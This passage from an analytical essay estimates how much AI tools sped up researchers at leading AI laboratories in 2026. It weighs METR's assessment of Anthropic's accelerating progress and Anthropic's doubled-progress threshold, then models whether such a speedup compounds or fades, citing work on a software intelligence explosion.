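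The code counts are strong evidence that writing code limits Anthropic's engineers less than it did in 2024, but poor evidence of how much more research gets done. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says they wouldn't have been made otherwise, so they were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

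Kwa's method for converting code volume into uplift is no longer very useful at this volume. For 45 times the code, it gives an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and about 12 if it is 2, and neither figure allows for wordy or barely useful code. The increase from 8 to 45 probably reflects some real gain in productivity, but it does not show that researchers became five times as productive over the summer.

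The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. An engineer whose AI writes 90 percent of the code isn't ten times as productive, because much of her job isn't coding. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April 2026. This suggests that Anthropic isn't unusual in how it writes code, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's researchers work. OpenAI's November measurements of its agents, described earlier, are more detailed, but they are success rates on research tasks, which don't translate directly into time saved.

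Researchers can also use AI tools often without working much faster. According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026), Claude was involved in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development by September, although it led only 26 percent. A researcher who asks Claude one question during a week-long project has involved it, but may not have saved much time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, still rated the model well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

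### A controlled comparison from late 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study released on November 30, reports a randomized experiment that didn't require anyone to give up AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, run as fast as possible. They randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time.

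People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour results of the Opus 4.6 group in about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could raise the result by choosing work that AI does well, and the study measured how well the script ran rather than how productive people felt. The result is therefore better evidence than a survey, but it only compares the two models with each other, so it can't establish how much either one helps compared with no AI.

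The task also suits AI unusually well. It has a clear goal and a score that a computer can check in minutes or hours, like the problems used in reinforcement learning. In a similar test, Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small model, without human help. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People who choose research projects or interpret puzzling results probably gained much less from the newer model than the participants in METR's pilot did.

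The 4.4 hours include only active human time, so waiting doesn't count if an agent runs alone while its user does something else. This is reasonable for measuring how much labor a person saves, but a project can still take nearly as long from start to finish, especially if it has to wait for experiments.

### How large was the uplift in 2026?

For researchers at a leading laboratory in mid-2026, the evidence best supports an uplift of about 1.5 to 2.5. Greenblatt's estimate is near the bottom of this range and Kwa's central estimate is at the top. METR's survey results for value, 1.4 to 2, fall mostly in the lower half. METR's respondents probably had weaker models than Anthropic's staff, which would make their gains smaller, but they may also have overstated those gains. The range excludes the fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll because Anthropic itself thought it was too high and the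 one direct test of such estimates found a large overestimate.

By late 2026 the uplift was probably higher, at about 2 to 3. METR's pilot gives a rough idea of the increase. If the newer model made half of a researcher's work 1.8 times as fast as the old one did, and the rest no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of about 1.3, which would raise the mid-2026 range to between 2 and 3.3. The mid-2026 estimates already include some of this gain, because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.6 by then, but Anthropic had also released models newer than Fable 5 by the end of the year.

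Both ranges are based heavily on evidence from Anthropic, and uplift could be well below them at a laboratory with weaker models or less practice at using agents. Within one laboratory, someone who mostly writes and speeds up code should gain much more than someone who mostly decides which results to believe. An average uplift of 4 or more in late 2026 is possible, but the evidence for it is mainly self-reports and counts of lines of code.

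## Has AI sped up a laboratory's overall progress?

By Greenblatt's rule, a researcher uplift of 2 to 3 speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. If software accounts for half to two thirds of a laboratory's overall progress, its models should then improve 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as before. But in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Either AI helps researchers more than the direct evidence suggests, something besides faster researchers contributed, or METR's estimate is too high.

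### What METR could examine

METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

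Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

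The hidden evidence may not have been decisive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to put it together. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

### How the index measures the pace

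The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats a benchmark much like an exam, in which a model's expected score depends on how far its capability lies above or below the exam's difficulty. For a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores together. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the index can follow progress after the older tests become too easy. Anthropic also supplied scores for models it had not released. To put those on the same timeline as public models, METR could use the day on which most employees gained access to them.

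In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the scores about equally well.

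With α at 1, a rise in score from 50 to 73 percent and a rise from 88 to 95 percent each count as one unit of capability. The formula is based on the assumption that very hard tasks are rare, so a model has to improve a lot to solve the last few. If the benchmark's tasks were instead spread evenly across difficulties, the second rise would be worth only about a third as much as the first. The two assumptions differ most near full marks, which is where the newest models score on many of Anthropic's tests.

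When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others distorts the comparison. The public figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the 1.4 estimate deserves more weight than news coverage gave it.

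The index also leaves out much of what researchers do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. Reinforcement learning trains models on tasks like these, so a model could gain many index points while barely improving at choosing a research direction.

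### One jump or a faster trend?

A single unusually good model could produce the same average as a faster trend. Suppose one model brought a jump worth eleven months of earlier progress, and later models improved at the old pace. Progress would average 1.9 times the old pace over the first year, about 1.45 times over two years, and less over longer periods.

The candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations that involve no lasting change: a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large amount of training compute. Catching up fits METR's observation that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison. The compute explanation is weaker, since METR was confident that faster growth in training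 compute had not caused the acceleration.

Anthropic's unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

One of those models later became Claude Mythos 5.2. In a separate evaluation based on access from September, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. This fits a faster trend, although a few good models in a row can't establish how long the trend will last. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so any acceleration came while people still did part of the work.

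### How much did AI contribute?

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is a subjective judgment. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Most of the reasoning is redacted.

The published interviews give mixed evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. The company was already growing during the earlier period, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the pace of hiring had increased.

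AI was mostly helping people do research and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

The 80 percent applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have brought the pace to 1.72. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI alone would have brought it to 1.32.

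### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the two conditions in the policy's July version. Overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

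In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its research. In its August public risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

The private version was less reassuring because its central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the uncertainty METR found is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from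 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because research can go twice as fast without immediately producing a dangerous system. METR (2026) had criticized the February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

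Later statements put Anthropic closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz cites late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Anthropic then told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

That conclusion depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes Anthropic's slow stretch, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 25% above the average, a 1.9-fold acceleration by METR's measure is about 1.5-fold by the policy's.

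### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. She reasons backwards through the inputs to progress, from effective compute to software and from software to labor.

The estimate first treats the pace of capability as the pace of effective compute. This works only if each doubling of effective compute still adds about as many index points as it used to. If a doubling now adds 1.3 times as many points, perhaps because newer methods suit checkable tasks better, then an index rising 1.9 times as fast reflects effective compute growing only about 1.5 times as fast. The later figures in the estimate would shrink accordingly.

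Software then has to make up for training compute, which didn't grow faster than before. If software used to supply a share f of overall progress, doubling the total requires software progress to speed up by

s = 1 + 1/f

This gives 3 if software supplied half of progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds, which matches Cotra's first estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. With METR's 80 percent, AI would account for a software speedup of 2.2 to 2.6, which is within the wider range.

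To estimate how much labor a software speedup requires, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labor and experiment compute equal weight. Software progress then rises with the square root of labor, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. The table compares this with other assumptions from the debate over compute bottlenecks. In every case, experiment compute stays on its earlier trend.

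| Assumption about labor and experiment compute | Software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labor's power 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor's power 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal powers (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| σ = 0.7, compute's weight 0.45 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 15 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor's power 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Cotra's assumption is near the middle, and even the most favorable row requires an uplift of 2.7. So the qualitative point holds up well as long as experiment compute didn't speed up too, but the exact uplift is far less certain.

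Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once progress speeds up, that difficulty rises faster, while staff still grows at about the same rate as before. AI's help must therefore keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

This correction grows the longer the faster pace lasts. Suppose software efficiency used to double twice a year, now improves 2.5 times as fast, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. After three months, efficiency is three quarters of a doubling ahead of the old trend. Research effort must be 1.36 times as high to compensate, which by Cotra's square rule takes 1.8 times the labor and raises the required uplift from 6.3 to 11.5. After a year, the required uplift is 71.

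An uplift of 71 isn't believable for researchers who still spend hours planning and checking. If progress ran at that pace for a year, either the difficulty of finding ideas rose more slowly than this example assumes, or extra experiment compute contributed to the progress. Cotra's figure of 10 is reasonable if AI had a large effect for only a few months, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. But Cotra's figure is the least secure number in the argument, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

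Cotra also notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement adds little support for the figure of 10, given how much people overestimated AI's help when METR timed them.

### Did experiment compute do part of the work?

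Cotra's calculation keeps experiment compute on its old trend. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible laboratory would buy more compute than that, because the researchers would have more ideas worth testing and each extra machine for experiments would be more valuable. On this account, METR's 80 percent combines the effect of faster researchers with the effect of the extra machines bought to keep up with them.

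Tadepalli works this out with Greenblatt's rule. If AI triples research labor, an extra machine for experiments is worth 1.8 times as much as before, because its value rises with the amount of labor per machine. If the price of machines hasn't changed, the laboratory should keep buying them until its experiment compute has tripled too. On a logarithmic scale, labor then contributes 55 percent of the speedup in software progress and compute 45 percent, matching their exponents in the rule.

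Applying this split to the 80 percent attributes 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration directly to AI and 36 percent to experiment compute, leaving 20 percent for everything else. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, lists the objections Tadepalli considers: extra machines may cost more as a laboratory buys more of them, the laboratory may adjust slowly, or labor may matter more than the rule assumes.

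Cost is the most serious of these. Extra compute has to come from a tight chip market or from training runs and paying customers. If the cost of one more machine rises by a factor of 2^e each time experiment compute doubles, the same model gives AI a direct share of

0.8 × (0.55 + e) / (1 + e)

| Rise in the cost of an extra machine with each doubling | AI's direct share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
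| None | 44% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 62% |

So a modest rise in cost brings AI's direct share back to half. The result is about as sensitive to slow adjustment. AI's direct share is again more than half if Anthropic made less than about three quarters of the ideal increase in experiment compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli would be shocked if a leading laboratory weren't constantly reconsidering how it allocates compute, which is fair, but reconsidering the allocation doesn't give the laboratory more machines. Anthropic's total spending on compute was already growing about fourfold a year. Tripling experiment compute relative to a trend like that within one year would mean a twelvefold increase, unless Anthropic took machines from final training runs.

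AI's direct share could be larger or smaller depending on the relative importance of labor. With a power of 0.7 for labor, the share is 56 percent. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI's cost estimates, in which laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute. That suggests a power below 0.55 and a smaller share.

Tadepalli's claim that experiment compute accounted for a substantial part of the progress is better supported than the claim that AI accounted for less than half. METR's staff interviews support the claim about compute. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were. METR's statement about compute is also consistent with this claim, because it rules out faster growth in training compute, not in experiment compute. METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli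 takes to mean that Anthropic can keep buying more.

METR may have counted differently. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the extra machines, so one can credit AI with everything those machines made possible. Tadepalli regards this as a charitable reading of the 80 percent. This way of counting is useful for estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed if AI had never helped with research. The direct share is the right number for predicting what AI assistance will do at a laboratory that can't buy more machines.

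The choice also matters for Anthropic's threshold, which excludes acceleration from compute. If overall progress doubled and AI gets credit for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If AI gets credit for 44 percent, the figure falls to 1.44.

### How much uplift does the acceleration require?

The table makes it possible to compare METR's estimates with the direct evidence on researcher uplift. Its figures are based on Greenblatt's rule and assume that AI accounts for 80 percent of each possible acceleration and that software used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. The last column also assumes, as Tadepalli proposes, that experiment compute rises above its trend by the same factor as labor. Neither column includes Cotra's correction for used-up ideas, which would raise the figures.

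| Pace of overall progress compared with before | Uplift needed if experiment compute stays on trend | Uplift needed if experiment compute rises equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7–2.0 | 1.4–1.5 |
| 1.4 | 2.0–2.5 | 1.5–1.6 |
| 1.9 | 3.8–5.1 | 2.1–2.4 |
| 3 | 9–14 | 3.4–4.2 |

An uplift of 2 to 3 can explain METR's main estimate of 1.9 only if experiment compute also grew much faster than before. It can explain the estimate of 1.4 from the analysis of all developers without that extra compute. If Anthropic's progress did nearly double and experiment compute stayed on trend, its researchers were probably getting an uplift of 4 or more, well above what the direct evidence supports. Greenblatt's numbers in Redwood Research's April analysis similarly imply that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

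The most likely explanation is a combination of an acceleration somewhat below 2, an uplift near or slightly above 3, and some extra experiment compute. A laboratory whose gains from reinforcement learning have flattened should therefore expect progress 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, if its uplift is 2 to 3 and its experiment compute stays on its old trend. To double its pace, it would need either much better AI assistance or many more machines for experiments.

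## Does a modest speedup build on itself or fade?

A laboratory whose AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast this year may not keep that pace next year. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which slows progress, but it also produces better AI, which helps more with research. Economists study these opposing effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation, and that Tadepalli applies to AI:

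dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the state of the technology, for example how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of training compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research effort, which combines research labor with experiment compute. The power λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, only 1.4 times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g:

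g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

As A rises, the growth rate falls unless research effort rises too. Steady growth therefore takes more research effort every year.

### What happens to a one-time speedup

Suppose λ is 1 and research effort grows 2.2-fold a year without help from AI. This is close to Tadepalli's estimate that staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Progress settles at a normal growth rate, where the growth in effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Now suppose AI doubles research effort overnight but never improves again. By Greenblatt's rule, this doubling requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5 if experiment compute stays on its old trend.

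| Time after the doubling | Growth rate compared with normal |
|---|---|
| At once | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 1.3 |
| 15 months | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 1.1 |

These figures illustrate the equation and are not a forecast. After t years the growth rate is 1/(1 − ½ · 2.2^(−t)) times normal. The speedup fades even though AI is still doubling research effort at the end of the table, because the laboratory has reached harder ideas sooner. A higher β makes ideas get harder faster for each step of progress, but it also slows normal progress. The two effects cancel, so β doesn't appear in the formula.

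The laboratory does stay ahead of where it would have been without the one-time boost. Its lead eventually reaches about ten and a half months, which is how long research effort would have taken to double anyway. If the boost had made progress 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the lead would reach about six months.

To keep software progress at 1.5 times its normal rate, research effort would have to grow 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If experiment compute stays on trend, AI has to supply the difference. By Greenblatt's rule, that means researcher uplift must roughly double every year, from 2.5, for example, to 5 after one year and 10 after two. In 2026, uplift at a leading laboratory seems to have risen by about a quarter in half a year. That is somewhat slower than doubling every year, but the estimates are too rough to rule out that pace.

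### When better AI adds to research effort

The fading example leaves out feedback, because its AI never improves. To include it, write research effort as

R = H · A^φ

where H stands for the people and machines that a laboratory would have without AI's help, and φ is the percentage by which effort rises when the technology improves by 1 percent. Putting this into the growth rate gives

g = δ · H^λ · A^(λφ − β)

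Now hold H fixed, so that the laboratory hires nobody and buys no machines. An improvement in A raises the growth rate only if λφ is greater than β, or equivalently if

φ · λ/β > 1

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The product of r and φ is the strength of the feedback. When this product is above one, each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round needs.

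Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate both outcomes with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same machines can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even as the number of researchers grows. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the time per doubling stays constant.

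In this example AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles research effort, and φ is 1. At a partly automated laboratory φ is probably lower, because a more efficient AI doesn't directly speed up tasks that only people can do. If r is 1.4 and φ is 0.5, the feedback strength is the product of the two, 0.7, which is too low to sustain an acceleration. An estimate of r above 1 therefore doesn't show that progress at such a laboratory will compound.

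### How large are the returns?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's work, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, the most relevant of the fields they cover, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Tadepalli cites a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

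These figures overstate the returns to research labor, because the progress also depended on growing experiment compute. AI adds labor but not compute, so by Greenblatt's rule the returns that matter for feedback shrink to 0.55 times r. The correction is larger if the exponents on labor and compute match their shares of research spending. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute takes about two thirds of that spending, which leaves labor an exponent of one third.

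| Field | Estimated r | With labor's power at 0.55 | With labor's power at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only the logic solvers' returns stay above one in the last column, and logic solvers have little in common with language models. The correction assumes that experiment compute grew about as fast as the number of researchers in the past. If it grew faster, the true returns are even lower.

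Most estimates of r measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, so they miss new abilities. They also leave out improvements made after pretraining. Eth and Davidson think correcting for either omission could double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) make these adjustments one at a time, starting from 1.4 for image recognition. They consider a laboratory that has automated all its research and whose compute no longer grows.

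| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining improve too | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick up easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6 and the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60 percent.

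The third step is the most important to dispute. It cuts the returns by only a quarter, while the spending argument implies a cut of two thirds. With that larger cut and the other steps unchanged, the result is about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden chose a small cut because near-frontier experiments never became more plentiful, as described earlier. If only those experiments matter, past progress already came from more researchers sharing a fixed number of them, so the old estimates need little correction. The cut should be larger if smaller experiments also matter, because researchers did get many more of those.

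### Can the same machines become more useful?

The disagreement over compute is partly about timescale. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labor can replace compute with today's technology, but better methods may make the same machines more productive next year. A low elasticity therefore doesn't settle whether progress can compound with constant compute.

To allow for this, suppose that improving the technology by 1 percent adds a percent to useful labor and e percent to the number of useful experiments that the same machines can run. With Greenblatt's powers, the feedback strength becomes

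r · (0.55a + 0.45e)

If a and e are both 1, the strength equals r, because better software multiplies labor and experiments equally. If a is 1 and e is zero, the strength is only 0.55 times r. For image recognition, with r at 1.4 and a at 1, the strength is 0.8 when e is zero and 1.1 when e is one half. The speedup can therefore go from fading to building on itself even if better methods only somewhat reduce the resources each experiment needs.

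Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. But predicting how a known training recipe will scale is easier than discovering whether a new one works. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, as in Whitfill and Wu's second equation, e is close to zero, and an elasticity below one then caps research effort.

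Partial automation also makes a high value of *a* less likely. AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a person may still have to decide what the result means. The calculation with *a* = 1 is therefore closer to what full automation could achieve than to what a laboratory had in 2026.

### More tasks at a lower cost

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper models how φ depends on what AI can do. In the model, better technology adds to research effort by raising AI's capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency covers how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute, and how well it does them.

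Neither making AI more efficient nor having it take on new tasks is enough alone. If AI becomes more efficient but takes on no new tasks, the work left to people limits research effort, as the earlier calculations showed. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. A laboratory with enough machines to run the equivalent of a thousand AI researchers still has only a thousand when they can do twice as many tasks. In the long run, whether research accelerates depends on the slower of the two kinds of progress.

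Each kind has its own returns. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns do the same for the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research. Tadepalli estimates both from recent growth rates, using

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of human-only work / ((1 − σ) · growth of research effort)

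All rates here are logarithmic, and the shrinkage includes only the part due to better software. As before, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations in which it exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

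Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of the simulations, which draw each uncertain input from a range meant to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli doesn't present this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model accounts for the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed to test ideas. The 49 percent figure therefore concerns whether AI labor could sustain an acceleration if compute for experiments were never scarce.

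Counting even part of the growth in experiment compute as research effort pushes the central estimate of returns below the threshold of one. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research labor by about 2.4, so estimated returns are close to one when only labor is counted. If research effort also includes the growth of experiment compute, it grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and returns fall to 0.8. The simulations include this faster growth only as the top of their range. If compute then stopped growing, feedback would be weaker still, unless better software reduced the compute that experiments need.

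The efficiency figure combines several estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, which implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Three studies of training efficiency make up the other half, with estimates ranging from less than 1.1-fold to 2.7-fold. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, more than learning everything else in the model combined.

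Capability returns look safer, but they rest on the time-horizon method, which implies much faster automation than Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads. Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 0.8 when it uses the index's rate for February to August 2026 instead. The index may understate what Claude could do, and half a year is a short period to project from. But the estimate of 3.45 is probably too high if companies automate tasks much more slowly than models learn to do them.

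If gains from reinforcement learning flattened, capability returns would fall further. If time horizons grew half as fast, Tadepalli's central estimate would fall to about 1.7, which still exceeds one. If σ were also zero, it would fall to 0.7. Efficiency might be affected less, since laboratories can keep making known abilities cheaper by training AI systems to imitate longer reasoning. In the model, there would then be plenty of cheap AI labor but too few new tasks to use it on.

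The model could be too pessimistic because it would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. Better choices might also improve all the work that follows. The agents Owen and Bye tested were far from that good at choosing directions, but a model fitted to past trends wouldn't predict such an AI.

### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the self-improvement loop loses some of its gains at every stage. Lambert agrees that AI has become central to AI development but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Lambert doubts all three conditions that a runaway loop would require: models that keep improving themselves, improvements that grow from one generation to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way.

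One source of friction is that AI does best when it has a single number to improve, while building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in training a model after pretraining lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes a small dataset meant to improve how a model followed instructions, which unexpectedly also made it better at mathematics. Optimizing a score for following instructions could not have revealed that gain. This friction lowers φ in the growth equation because improvements on measurable tasks add less to research as a whole.

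Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions, which lowers λ. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r is proportional to λ, so if duplication cut λ by a third, their central estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. Eth and Davidson expect the opposite, because AI systems can share information and coordinate more easily than people can. Lambert's view seems more plausible for a laboratory where people still assign the work.

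Decisions about spending and hardware add further delays. A company may let an agent tune a small program freely, but it is unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of compute without human approval.

These are good reasons to expect weaker feedback at a partly automated laboratory, though Lambert doesn't measure how much weaker. The estimates of r already include some of this friction, since human researchers also duplicate each other's work and argue over budgets. A reader who replied to the earlier essay pointed out that forecasts of an explosion assume AI that also beats people at the messy parts of research. Lambert's argument is therefore stronger against a feedback loop in 2026 than against one without people.

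Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. If each doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points to a capability index, steady exponential growth in effective compute produces a straight line on that index. Lambert's forecast is therefore compatible with exponential growth in effective compute, but not with a line that keeps bending upwards.

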